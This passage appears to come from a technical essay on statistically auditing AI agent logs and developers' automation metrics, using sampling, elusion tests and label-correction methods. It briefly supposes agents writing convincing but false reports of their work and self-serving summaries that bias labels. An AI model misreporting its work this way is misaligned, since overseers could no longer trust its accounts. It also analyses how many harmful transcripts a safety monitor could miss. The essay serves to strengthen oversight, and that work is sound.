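The weak point of this adjustment is the estimate of ρ. An assurer can estimate it from an earlier audit or a pilot sample, but a sample without deviations doesn't show whether deviations cluster. If 2,000 independent actions were all clean, the upper limit on the deviation rate would be 0.15% at 95% confidence. With a design effect of 10.8, it would be roughly 1.6%. If deviations filled whole sessions, so that ρ was 1, 40 clean sessions would support a limit of only 7.2%. An assurer with no evidence about ρ should use the 7.2% limit.

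For some errors, the correlation is 1 because of how sessions are labeled. Under the invented developer's counting rules, a subagent's session takes its parent's label, so if the parent's label is wrong, every subagent's label is wrong too. If each parent has five subagents, checking the labels of 50 parents and all their subagents covers 300 labels but gives no more information than checking the 50 parents alone.

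### Drawing in two stages

Two-stage sampling draws sessions first, then actions within each selected session. The selection probabilities at the two stages have to be set together. Suppose one session has 10 actions and another has 1,000. If both sessions are equally likely to be selected and the assurer judges ten actions from each, an action in the short session is 100 times as likely to be sampled as one in the long session. The sample would then overrepresent actions from short sessions.

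If actions had unequal chances of selection, the assurer can correct for this afterwards by weighting each action by one divided by its chance of selection. A neater solution is to select sessions in proportion to their number of actions, much as monetary-unit sampling selects them in proportion to hours, and then judge the same number of actions in each. A session with 100 times as many actions as another is then 100 times as likely to be selected, but each of its actions is 1/100 as likely to be drawn once it is, so every action has the same overall chance. Where subagents are common, the assurer can add a first stage that draws whole families of a parent and its subagents.

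Taking every *k*th record is riskier within sessions than across the log, because agents work in loops. An agent repairing a program may repeat the same five steps for hours: read a file, edit it, run the tests, read the results, save the change. If the assurer takes every 50th action, every selected action is at the same point in the loop. The sample would have a one-in-five chance of consisting entirely of saved changes, and would otherwise contain none. Selecting by clock time can cause the same problem, since sessions that start exactly on the hour are likely to be scheduled jobs.

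The advantage of systematic selection over random positions is that it spreads a sample evenly over a list sorted by project or date. An assurer who wants that spread could draw ten small systematic samples, each with a different random start, instead of one large one. If the ten results differ much more than chance would explain, the list probably has a pattern.

### Dividing the log into strata

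The gap between the heaviest users of agents and the rest is growing. According to OpenAI's update to its September report, the median researcher used $2,400 of tokens a day in October, up 62% in a month, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, up 105%. The ratio between the two rose from about 7.6 to 9.6. When use is this unequal, a random sample of sessions may consist largely of heavy users' work. It can also miss a small project altogether. If a project accounts for 10,000 of the invented developer's 10 million sessions, a random sample of 300 sessions has a 74% chance of containing none of them, even if that project's agents have access to the most sensitive systems.

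Stratified sampling prevents this. The assurer divides the log into groups, or strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Project, model, session length and monitor flag are all plausible ways to divide an agent log:

- Teams use agents differently, so labels may be more reliable in one project than in another.
- A model that the developer introduced in the middle of the quarter may make new kinds of error.
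- Long sessions account for most of the hours and are harder to label.
- The sessions that a monitor flagged are few and more likely to contain something serious, so the assurer may want to read many more of them than their numbers would justify.

Stratifying by all four variables at once soon becomes impractical. Twenty projects, three models, three length classes and a yes-or-no flag make 360 strata, so a sample of 300 sessions is too small to include one from each.

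Stratification also makes an estimate more precise when the groups differ. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed on their own in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% that involve launching them, and 25% that involve writing code to serve models. If these three kinds of task were equally common, a stratified sample with equal numbers from each would need about 22% fewer tasks than a simple random sample to estimate the overall success rate with the same precision.

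The assurer then has to decide how many records to take from each stratum. Proportional allocation gives a stratum with 5% of the sessions 5% of the sample. Neyman allocation also takes account of how much the records within each stratum vary:

*n*ₕ = *n* × *N*ₕσₕ / (*N*₁σ₁ + *N*₂σ₂ + …)

Here *N*ₕ is the number of records in stratum *h*, σₕ is their standard deviation, and *n* is the total sample. For a yes-or-no property with rate *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

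Suppose the invented developer's labelling program marks 5% of its labels as uncertain, and experience suggests that 40% of those are wrong, compared with 0.5% of the others. For a sample of 300, Neyman allocation selects 80 uncertain labels and 220 others, while proportional allocation selects 15 and 285. A proportional sample would need about 600 labels to match the precision of Neyman allocation, and a simple random sample would need about 865.

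The assurer must weight each stratum's error rate by its share of the log. Suppose uncertain labels make up 5% of the log, and the audit finds errors in 32 of the 80 uncertain labels sampled and one of the 220 others. The weighted error rate is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 0.45%, or about 2.4%. Pooling the results without weights gives 33/300, or 11%, which overstates the log's error rate because uncertain labels are overrepresented in the sample.

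### A plan for auditing insurance claims

Auditors of health insurance claims also deal with many small records and a few large ones. Cohen and Naus (2007), in *A representative sampling plan for auditing health insurance claims*, work through an example of 8,000 claims they invented to resemble data they had seen. The audit is meant to support a demand for repayment of money that an insurance plan overpaid. Auditors check extremely large claims individually, outside the sample, and divide the rest into six groups by dollar amount.

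Neyman allocation needs the smallest total sample for a given precision, but Cohen and Naus point out that auditors rarely know the standard deviations in advance. Their own plan uses only what the auditor already knows, the claimed amounts. In each group, the average claim in the sample should be within 5% of the group's true average, with 95% probability. The sample size for a group is

*n* = *z*²*VN* / (*g*²(*N* − 1) + *z*²*V*)

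where *N* is the number of claims, *V* the variance of their amounts, *g* the permitted gap and *z* is 1.96. The smallest claims average $120 with a variance of 703, so *g* is $6 and the formula gives 74 of the 4,000 claims.

The first four columns below come from the example. The last column, calculated from the example's results, shows how Neyman allocation would have divided the same 241 claims if the auditors had known how much the overpayments varied.

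| Claim amount | Claims | Sampled | Overpaid claims in sample | Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $200 | 4,000 | 74 | 4 | 23 |
| $200–499 | 2,200 | 54 | 6 | 59 |
| $500–999 | 1,000 | 39 | 6 | 23 |
| $1,000–1,999 | 500 | 33 | 6 | 35 |
| $2,000–3,999 | 200 | 27 | 8 | 52 |
| $4,000–6,999 | 100 | 14 | 6 | 49 |

To project the overpayment, the auditor multiplies the average overpayment in each group's sample by the number of claims in the group and adds the results. The total is about $330,000, or 10% of the $3.3 million claimed, and the 300 largest claims account for just over half of it. Two ratio-based estimators give almost the same total.

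Because the party that overpaid wants its money back, Cohen and Naus calculate a lower limit, an amount that the true overpayment very probably exceeds. At 95% confidence, this limit is about $214,000. The Neyman allocation in the table would have raised the limit to roughly $243,000 without checking more claims, mainly by examining half of the largest claims instead of one in seven.

Cohen and Naus accept that loss of precision for the sake of fairness. A sample with unusually large claims would favour the party demanding repayment, because large claims leave more room for large overpayments, and a sample with unusually small claims would favour its opponent. A sample whose averages match the population's favours neither party. In their example, the weighted average claim in the sample is $418.75, and the true average is $417.94. An assurer of agent logs could publish the same comparison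 for session length, which would make it harder for a developer to blame a bad result on an unusual sample.

An assurer who tests a reported total usually needs an upper limit instead. Reversing the sign in Cohen and Naus's formula gives an upper limit of about $446,000. Like difference estimates generally, such limits are less dependable when the sample contains only a few large errors.

### What a clean sample of unflagged transcripts leaves open

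Stratifying by monitor flag makes it easy to study what a monitor caught, but its misses are much harder to find because they are scattered among a very large number of ordinary records.

Mint and Business Today report that Anthropic's offline monitor raises about 100,000 flags a week, at a rate of one to two per 1,000 transcripts, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language report, gives the same rate but refers to "cases" where Business Today refers to transcripts. Because the weekly total is inferred from rounded press figures, an assurer would have to replace it with a count from the log.

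Suppose the assurer reads 3,000 random unflagged transcripts from one week, which takes 500 hours at ten minutes each, and finds none that the monitor should have flagged. By the formula for a clean sample, the upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Applied to 50 to 100 million transcripts, that is 50,000 to 100,000 missed cases a week, so the monitor could be missing as many transcripts as it flags.

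The comparison looks worse for serious cases. Only about 50 transcripts a week reach a human. If all 50 were serious and the unflagged pile contained another 50,000 serious cases, the monitor would be catching about one in a thousand, yet the sample of 3,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time. The true number of misses may well be zero, but a sample of 3,000 with no serious cases can't rule out 50,000 misses with more than about 95% confidence.

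Enlarging the sample lowers the limit on missed cases only slowly. To show that the monitor catches at least half of the serious cases, the assurer would have to rule out 50 or more misses, which takes about 2.9 million clean transcripts out of 50 million. Showing that it catches 90% would take nearly 20 million. Reading 3,000 transcripts every week for a quarter is more realistic and would take about 6,500 hours. If all 39,000 were clean, the limit would be 50,000 to 100,000 missed cases for the whole quarter instead of for each week.

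Targeted reading is a better way to find misses. If the monitor gives each transcript a suspicion score, the assurer can draw heavily from those just below the threshold for flagging. If a sample of 3,000 from the million highest-scoring unflagged transcripts contained no misses, the assurer could limit its estimate of misses in that group to about 1,000. The assurer would learn nothing about harmful transcripts with very low scores, which probably matter most. The assurer could also plant harmful transcripts and count how many the monitor flags. If the monitor flagged all of 300 planted cases, the assurer could conclude with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99% of such cases, but real misconduct may not resemble the planted kind.

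### Elusion tests in legal document review

In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over documents relevant to the case, and companies often search millions of emails with keywords or classification software. An elusion test checks a random sample of the documents that the search left behind, known as the null set. The elusion rate is the share of relevant documents in that sample. The law firm Hunton's note *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes a ruling in which Judge Johnston recommended the test for a keyword search, although lawyers more commonly use it with classification software.

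A patent dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL shows how little a low elusion rate can mean. In March 2023, Deal Genius produced 54 documents after a court-ordered repeat of several email searches. It then sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in its null set and found two more relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. That is well below the 2% that *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, by the court-appointed special master Philip Favro, mentions as an example of a rate below which the parties might agree to stop searching.

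The 0.08% elusion rate looked poor in absolute numbers. The null set had grown to about 660,000 documents by June. According to a summary of the case by the law firm Sidley, applying the rate to all of them meant that about 530 relevant documents were still missing, roughly ten times the 54 that the searches had found. Even a 2% elusion rate would have meant more than 13,000 missed documents. Favro notes that where relevant documents are rare to begin with, which lawyers call low richness, the parties may want to continue searching despite a low elusion rate.

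O2COOL proposed one additional search term, which matched 28 documents, all of them relevant. A second term matched 50, of which 18 were new, but Deal Genius refused to review them, arguing in part that O2COOL had missed a deadline. Favro ordered Deal Genius to review them and produce any relevant ones. Someone who understood the dispute found 28 relevant documents with one query, while a random sample of 2,397 documents had contained two. The sample was still useful because it showed that relevant documents remained to be found.

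The parties mainly want to know recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. ACEDS's *There is no one-size-fits-all sample size appropriate for TAR validation*, from an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an invented example in which a sample of 1,078 documents from the discard pile contains three relevant ones. At 95% confidence, between 60 and 810 relevant documents remain in the pile. Since the search had found about 4,000, its recall was between 83% and 99%. If it had found only 40, the same sample would put recall between 5% and 40%. Agent monitoring is much closer to the second situation.

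An elusion sample can also make recall look too high if some of the documents counted as found are not relevant, because the numerator is then too large. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends sampling the documents that reviewers had already accepted or rejected as well as the null set. For a monitor, this means checking a sample of flagged transcripts too. If 90% of the flags were false alarms, counting every flag as a catch would inflate the monitor's apparent recall.

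### One limit for the whole rejected pile

*SemReuse* (Tran-Truong, Kieu and colleagues, 2027) builds an elusion test with exact limits into a document search system. The system uses a language model to decide, for example, whether each document in a collection is about baseball. It saves work by reusing old answers. If the model has already decided that a document is not about sports, the system provisionally rejects it for baseball without asking again. Because such inferences can be wrong, the model then judges a random sample of the rejected documents.

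Suppose the rejected pile contains *M* documents, and *k* of the *m* sampled ones turn out to be relevant. The upper limit *U* is the largest number of relevant documents in the pile that would still give at least a 5% chance of finding *k* or fewer. The system adds the *k* documents to its results, so at most *U* − *k* remain. If it has now found *F* relevant documents in total,

recall ≥ *F* / (*F* + *U* − *k*)

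The limit comes from the hypergeometric model, which differs noticeably from the binomial only when the population is small. For Deal Genius, *U* is about 1,550 and *F* is 56, so the sample guarantees recall of only about 3.5% for those searches.

Tran-Truong and colleagues also compare a single limit for all the rejected documents with separate limits for each group. Separate limits add up to a higher total because each needs its own allowance for sampling risk and all must hold at once. Suppose an assurer divides 50 million unflagged transcripts into four equal strata, reads 750 from each and finds no misses. The pooled sample gives a limit of 50,000 misses, while four separate limits that are jointly valid at 95% confidence add up to about 292,000. An assurer who wants to make a statement about each project has to accept the higher total, but one who wants only the total should pool.

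In the experiments, the gain from pooling depended on how much of the work was auditing. On a collection of newsgroup posts, with perfect information about how the searches were related, pooling cut model calls by a factor of 4.46, compared with 3.52 for separate limits. When the system had to guess the relationships, the factors were nearly equal (2.26 with pooling and 2.25 with separate limits), because most of the extra work went into correcting wrong guesses.

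The audit sample barely grew with the size of the collection. On a set of news articles, it averaged 29 model calls per search for both 8,000 and 120,000 articles. The number of relevant articles grew in proportion to the collection, so the recall target allowed more misses. The required sample rises steeply when relevant documents are rarer, which is why showing that a monitor catches 90% of serious cases takes millions of transcripts.

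If the limit does not meet the target, the system has the model judge every document in one group of rejected documents, recalculates the limit, and repeats this with further groups until the limit meets the target. It fixes the order of the groups before sampling and divides the permitted error among all possible stopping points, so stopping early does not weaken the guarantee. In 10.8 million simulated audits across 540 settings, no setting exceeded its permitted failure rate.

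Repairing a bad search took far more model calls than detecting it. In a test with a real language model and 47 searches of 2,000 documents each, judging every document would have taken 94,000 calls. Without audits, the system would have halved the work but found only 69% of the relevant documents. The audits added about 8,000 calls, and reading the groups that failed added another 31,000, which eliminated nearly all of the reduction. An assurer may face a similar problem. A modest sample can show that a monitor misses many transcripts, but finding them could require running better software on the full set.

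SemReuse treats the language model's own answers as the truth, so its guarantee is relative to those answers. In the experiments, any two models agreed on 92% to 97% of documents but shared only 49% to 70% of the documents they judged relevant. When relevant records are rare, two judges can agree on almost all records because most are obviously irrelevant, and still disagree about a large share of the relevant ones.

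## Classifications that depend on judgement

The sample size calculations so far assume that a reviewer can tell a right label from a wrong one. This may be the weakest assumption in the audit for a label such as "led by AI", because the reviewer has no equivalent of an invoice or bank record to check the label against.

Suppose a researcher asks an agent why a model's accuracy has dropped. The agent suggests three causes, the researcher replies "try the second one first", and the agent finds the fault and repairs it over the next four hours. One reviewer may say that AI led the session because the agent did nearly everything from a short request, while another may call it collaboration because the person made the one decision that mattered. Epoch AI's descriptions of "collaborates" and "leads" could support either answer.

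### How Anthropic and OpenAI classified their records

Anthropic's 26% figure is based on Claude's ratings of about 15,000 research tasks in 542 groups. If Claude gave each group a single level, a group in which AI led 15 of 28 tasks would have counted towards the 26% in full or not at all. If all groups also had the same weight, moving one from "collaborates" to "leads" would have added about 0.2 percentage points. An assurer would not need to sample the groups, because two people could each spend half an hour on every group and rate all 542 in about 540 hours of work between them.

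There seems to be no published figure for how often Claude's ratings match those of people who know the work. The index put the share of work at "leads" below 1% in February, so Claude wrongly gave that rating to less than 1% of the work that month. Even if the same version of Claude rated August's work by the same rules, that limit may not hold for August, when much more of the work was probably close to the threshold for "leads".

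Anthropic did publish a check on a different classifier, in an analysis of its coding agent, Claude Code. A model read each session's transcript and assigned the session to one of nine kinds of work. Anthropic then compared these labels with telemetry, the measurements that software records automatically. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. This supports the label where the model applied it, but it does not show how many sessions with code changes received another label. Telemetry also cannot show who led the work, because it can record that 300 lines changed but not whose idea the change was.

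OpenAI uses a classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It restricted the analysis to tasks for which it could find a ground-truth outcome and left out those whose outcome remained uncertain. It also dropped any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users from its graph of success rates. It grouped the tasks by difficulty, using an estimate of how long a person would take. Success rates generally rose between January and July. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so a successful task is not necessarily one that the agent led.

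### What happens when uncertain cases are left out

A classifier might examine 100,000 sessions and judge that 60,000 succeeded, 20,000 failed and 20,000 are uncertain. Leaving out the uncertain sessions gives a success rate of 60,000 / 80,000, or 75%. The true rate would be 60% if all the uncertain sessions had failed and 80% if they had all succeeded. The published 75% is right only if uncertain sessions succeed as often as the rest. That seems unlikely, since an agent that finishes a job usually leaves clearer evidence than one that gets halfway.

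Exclusions can also create a trend. In this invented example, agents succeed at exactly half of their tasks in both months, but their failures become harder to recognise, perhaps because they now write convincing reports on work that doesn't hold up:

| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that succeeded | 500 | 500 |
| of which the classifier was uncertain about | 50 | 50 |
| Tasks that failed | 500 | 500 |
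| of which the classifier was uncertain about | 50 | 200 |
| Reported success rate | 50% | 60% |

The ten-point rise comes entirely from the 150 extra failures that dropped out of the calculation.

OpenAI's other two filters could have similar effects. Tasks with a ground-truth outcome are likely to be more concrete, such as repairing a failing test. If agents succeeded at 70% of those and at 40% of an equal number of open-ended tasks, the reported rate would be 70% but the overall rate would be 55%. The minimum of 50 sessions and 50 users is sensible because small groups give erratic percentages. But researchers may not give agents many tasks of a difficult kind until the agents have become fairly good at them, and the graph would then omit the months when the agents mostly failed.

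The difficulty estimates also need checking. If a classifier reads the whole session before estimating how long a task would take a human, an agent's six hours of failed attempts can make a one-hour task look much longer. The failure then counts against four-to-eight-hour tasks, and the success rate for one-hour tasks looks better than it should. An assurer could have someone estimate the time from the request alone and check whether any tasks move to a different time group.

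Uncertain sessions are easy to test if the developer keeps a list of them. Suppose reviewers read 100 of the 20,000 at random and find that 30 succeeded and 60 failed, but can't classify the other 10 either. The overall success rate is then between 66% and 68%, depending on how the unclassified sessions are counted, with an additional sampling margin of about two points. If a developer published the number of excluded sessions beside its success rate, readers could at least work out the widest possible range.

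Counting missing answers as negative is no better than dropping them. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company's summary of a survey had counted one missing response as negative. In a survey of 20 people, one answer changes the result by five percentage points. METR dropped the objection in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which allows for changes it expected Anthropic to make. It still thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions.

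### Building reference labels

The usual way to build reference labels is to write down the criteria, have two people apply them separately, and have a third settle the disagreements.

For the line between "collaborates" and "leads", the criteria might turn on four questions:

- Did the researcher's request state only a goal, or did it also set out the steps?
- Who chose the next step after each result?
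- Did any correction by a person change the approach, or only a detail?
- Did the person approve the result as a whole, or put it together from pieces?

The criteria also need a rule for combining the answers. For instance, a session might count as AI-led only if the agent chose most of the next steps and no more than one correction changed the approach. The limit of one correction is arbitrary, but a different assurer could apply the same rule and get much the same result, which is not true of a criterion like "completes most of the task". Reviewers should try the criteria on perhaps 50 practice sessions and revise them before opening the real sample. The practice sessions cannot count towards the result, because the reviewers shaped the criteria around them.

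A harder problem is that the log may omit the human part of the work. Two researchers may spend an hour at a whiteboard working out what to try, then give the agent a request that looks high-level. A reviewer who sees only the log would credit the agent with their plan. This error nearly always overstates AI's contribution, because people record less of their work than agents do. An assurer can either interview the researchers behind a subsample of sessions or have the developer narrow its claim to the share of sessions that AI led after the request arrived. The independent evaluators whom Anthropic plans to embed would be well placed to do the interviews.

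Each reviewer should work without knowing the model's label, the other reviewer's answer, or whether the session comes from a group where the assurer expects errors. A visible label is especially likely to sway reviewers when a session is borderline. Reviewers also need to be able to answer "cannot tell", and the assurer has to report how often they do. Otherwise, these answers would bring back the exclusions criticised above.

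The third person, the adjudicator, reviews the sessions on which the two reviewers differ. Sending the adjudicator some of the agreed sessions as well can catch errors that both reviewers make, which would otherwise stay in the reference labels. For a sample of 1,000 sessions at ten minutes each, two reviewers need about 333 hours in total. If they disagree on 80 sessions and the adjudicator spends 20 minutes on each, that adds about 27 hours.

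Finding suitable reviewers may be harder than paying for their hours. They need to understand AI research well enough to recognise the decision that mattered, and most people with that knowledge work for the developer or one of its competitors.

### What agreement between reviewers shows

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of sessions to which both reviewers give the same label. Its weakness is that two people who labelled at random would also agree fairly often. If each calls 23% of sessions AI-led, chance alone gives 0.23 × 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.77, or 65% agreement. Cohen's kappa, the most common agreement statistic, removes this part:

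κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. These are three invented sets of 1,000 records:

| | AI-led, balanced disagreement | AI-led, one-sided disagreement | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers say yes | 190 | 190 | 5 |
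| Only reviewer A says yes | 40 | 0 | 5 |
| Only reviewer B says yes | 40 | 80 | 5 |
| Both say no | 730 | 730 | 985 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% | 99% |
| Kappa | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.49 |

Both sets of AI-led labels have a kappa above 0.6, which a common rule of thumb treats as good, and the two kappas are nearly the same. Where the disagreement is balanced, each reviewer puts the AI-led share at 23%. Where it is one-sided, reviewer A puts the share at 19% and reviewer B at 27%. For a published share, whether the disagreement is balanced matters more than kappa, so an assurer should publish the four counts.

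The reviewers agree 99% of the time on whether an action is harmful, but they agree on only five of the 15 actions that at least one of them considered harmful. This disagreement lowers kappa much more than it lowers raw agreement. However, when events are rare, a low kappa can depend on a handful of cases, and reclassifying three of them could change it a great deal. No agreement statistic detects a mistake that both reviewers make.

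Published agreement figures for agent transcripts are scarce, and they concern success or failure. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of cooperating agents into 14 types. Human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88, and a language model's labels agreed with theirs at 0.77. The annotators had refined the definitions together over several rounds, so 0.88 is probably close to the best that people can do. Reviewers working only from the written definitions would likely agree less.

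In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues had experts judge 1,302 runs by agents that operate websites. Experts who judged the same run agreed about its success roughly 89% of the time. For each of the 12 AI judges in the study, at least 30% of the runs it labelled successful had failed according to the experts. Current models would probably do better. There seems to be no comparable figure for people or models that apply Epoch AI's scale to agent sessions, so an assurer would have to produce one.

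### Correcting the 26%

Once the reference labels exist, the assurer can use them to correct the published share. The invented developer's model labels 26% of 10 million sessions as AI-led. Reviewers build reference labels for 1,000 random sessions, of which the model had labelled 260 as AI-led:

| | Reference: AI-led | Reference: not AI-led | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: AI-led | 185 | 75 | 260 |
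| Model: not AI-led | 45 | 695 | 740 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

The model wrongly applied the label 75 times and wrongly withheld it 45 times. Its labels therefore overstate the share by (75 − 45) / 1,000, or three percentage points, and the corrected share is 23%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call this approach *Prediction-powered inference*. It combines a model's predictions for a large set of records with correct answers for a small random part of it. For an average, the estimate is

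θ = (1/*N*) × Σ *f*ᵢ + (1/*n*) × Σ (*y*ⱼ − *f*ⱼ)

The first sum averages the model's labels, *f*, over all *N* records, where *f* is 1 for AI-led records and 0 otherwise. The second averages the difference between the reference label, *y*, and the model's label over the *n* reviewed records. An auditor would recognise the second part as difference estimation, applied to labels instead of dollar amounts.

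The margin at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(σ²_*f* / *N* + σ²_(*y*−*f*) / *n*)

where the two σ² terms are the variances of the model's labels and of the gaps. With 10 million sessions, the first term is negligible. (It is zero if those sessions are the whole log, since nothing is left to sample.) The variance of the gaps is 0.12 − 0.03², or 0.119, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.119 / 1,000), about 2.1 points. The true share is between 20.9% and 25.1%. The developer's 26% is too high, although AI did lead more than a fifth of the sessions.

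Without the model's labels, the 1,000 reviews would give the same 23% estimate but a margin of about 2.6 points. Reaching the 2.1-point margin with reviews alone would take nearly 1,500 sessions. The labels help because they correct for some of the chance variation in which sessions are sampled. If the sample had contained 275 sessions labelled AI-led instead of 260, with the same 120 errors, the estimate from reviews alone would have been 24.5%. The combined estimate would have stayed at 23%, because the assurer knows that 26% of sessions in the whole log have that label.

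The gain disappears if the model makes too many errors. If it made 200 errors in the 1,000 sessions instead of 120, with the same correction of three points, the margin would be 2.8 points, and the assurer would do better to ignore the model. A later version of the method, *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023), avoids this by multiplying each model label by a weight λ, which the assurer calculates from the reviewed sample. A λ of 1 gives the original method, and a λ of 0 uses the reviews alone. In the worked example, the best weight is about 0.65, and the margin falls to 1.9 points.

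This calculation depends heavily on blind review. If the reviewers had seen the model's labels and accepted half of the wrong ones, they would have found about 60 errors instead of 120. The corrected share would be 24.5%, which is further from the truth, but it would look more precise because the margin would shrink to about 1.5 points.

The margin is also calculated as if the reference labels were correct. If 100 of the 1,000 sessions are borderline, and a lenient reviewer would label all of them AI-led while a strict one would label none of them AI-led, the AI-led share can differ by ten percentage points for the same sample. An assurer could report the share under both a strict and a lenient reading of the criteria, each with its own margin.

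### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists met the same problem with imperfect medical tests. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, derived a correction from two properties of the test. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test detects, here 185 of 230, or 80.4%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears, here 695 of 770, or 90.3%. The corrected share is

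(labelled share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the invented developer, the formula gives (0.26 + 0.903 − 1) / (0.804 + 0.903 − 1), which is again 23%. The margin is about 2.8 points, wider than with the reviews alone, because the formula uses the reviews only to measure the model's accuracy and leaves out how many of the reviewed sessions were AI-led.

The formula's advantage is that it can use accuracy figures measured on other sessions. An assurer could measure sensitivity and specificity on a set of sessions chosen so that half are AI-led, or carry them over from an earlier quarter. If the model labelled 40% of next quarter's sessions as AI-led and was as accurate as before, the formula would give a true share of about 43%. Subtracting three points again would give 37%. The model overstated the share when AI-led sessions were uncommon, because it had so many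 other sessions to mislabel, but it understates the share when they are common.

Reusing these figures for other logs is risky, though, because a model's accuracy can change with the work. Sessions get longer, researchers phrase requests differently, and the developer may replace the model that assigns the labels. The formula also gives unreliable results when true cases are rare. If the model labelled 8% of sessions as AI-led, the corrected share would be −2.5%, because at a specificity of 90.3% the model would label 9.7% of sessions as AI-led even in a log that had none. For harmful actions, which may be one in many thousands, a tiny error in the specificity would overwhelm the result.

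Researchers who use language models to grade other models have recently studied both corrections. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the Rogan-Gladen formula to a judge's scores, with confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in both the scores and the judge's measured accuracy. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the two approaches and derives conditions under which prediction-powered methods give strictly smaller variance in large samples. An assurer who can draw a fresh random sample from the log should therefore use the prediction-powered estimate. Rogan-Gladen is the fallback for a quarter when nobody could review a new sample.

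### Having a model read every session

If a model can label 10 million sessions for the developer, another can read all of them for the assurer, so why sample? Cost no longer rules out reading every session. At an average of 200,000 tokens a session, the log would contain 2 trillion tokens, and reading it at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens would cost $2 million. That is a lot for an audit but not much for a company that runs 5 million agent-hours a quarter.

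Auditors already test some whole populations with software, for example by matching every recorded sale with a shipping record and a payment. A mismatch is a fact, even if its cause is unclear. A model that reads a session and decides who led it makes a judgement, and reading more sessions does not make its judgements more accurate. If someone treated the 10 million labels as a random sample of correct answers, the usual formula would give 26% with a margin of 0.03 points. The actual error in the worked example is three points, which is a hundred times that margin.

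A full reading removes sampling risk but not these errors, so the assurer still needs the human-reviewed sample and the calculation above. A more accurate model reduces the number of human reviews needed. If the assurer's model were wrong on 3% of sessions instead of 12%, with errors balanced in both directions, about 250 reviews would give the 2.1-point margin that previously required 1,000.

Having a model read the whole log is most useful for finding individual cases. A random sample of a few hundred sessions would probably miss 1,000 deliberately altered labels, but the model might find hundreds of them if the alterations leave recognisable traces. The model can also break down the share by project or week, where a human-reviewed sample would be too small, though the assurer would need human reviews from each group before trusting the differences between them.

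The assurer has to test the model on different sessions from those used to adjust its instructions. If the assurer rewrites the instructions until the model's labels match the reviewers' labels on 1,000 sessions, its error rate on those sessions will be a poor guide to its error rate on the rest of the log. It is safer to adjust the instructions on 200 sessions, freeze the model version and the wording, and then measure the errors on 1,000 new sessions.

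Agents also write much of the log that the model reads. If an agent ends its sessions by confidently describing what it did "independently", the model may be more likely to label them AI-led, even if nobody intended this. The assurer can test for this by deleting the agents' summaries from a few thousand sessions and having the model relabel those sessions.

### When both sides use the same model

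The developer's model and the assurer's model may agree only because they make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong on 12% of sessions. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 21% of sessions and both be wrong on 1.4%. If they disagree on 8% instead, each model makes a third of its errors alone, and both are wrong on another 8%, or 800,000 sessions. Comparing the two sets of labels would reveal none of these shared errors. If both used the same model and the same instructions, nearly all the errors would be shared.

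Choosing a different company's model gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of benchmark results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models, which an assurer would want to use, had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

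*Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for AI programmers, lists what outside verification of Anthropic's metrics would require. The automation index would need a common method and a check of the judging model by a third party or another company's model. The split of computing power would need the classifier to be rerun on random subsamples. Rerunning the same classifier would show whether its results are repeatable, but a classifier can repeat the same error every time. A check by another company's model would find some errors but miss those that both models make.

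Human reviewers can find the shared errors by checking sessions on which the models agree. In the example, the models agree on 9.2 million sessions and are both wrong on 800,000 of them, or 8.7%. A random sample of 300 agreed sessions would contain about 26 of these errors. An assurer who sent only the disagreements to human reviewers would find none of the shared errors.

Comparisons between companies have a related weakness. According to Business Today, Anthropic argues that other AI companies could publish similar measurements regularly. If each company used its own model as the rater, a five-point gap between two companies could reflect differences between the raters rather than the research. Having every company's model rate the same set of sessions, with existing human reference labels, would show how much of the gap comes from the raters.

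### What the PCAOB requires when software does the analysis

In June 2024, the PCAOB adopted amendments on technology-assisted analysis, meaning procedures that use software to examine electronic information. The amendments apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 and do not cover AI logs. They mostly describe what the auditor still has to do after the software has finished, and they set no minimum accuracy for the tool.

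When auditors use criteria to select items for investigation, they have to consider whether those items are misstatements, point to a weak control or reveal a risk that the original plan missed. They also need evidence to evaluate management's explanations. If the assurer's model flagged 40,000 sessions with doubtful labels, the developer's claim that these were unusual cases would not be enough without evidence. The assurer could investigate a random sample of the 40,000, but could not project the result to the rest of the log, because the model selected those sessions for their doubtful labels.

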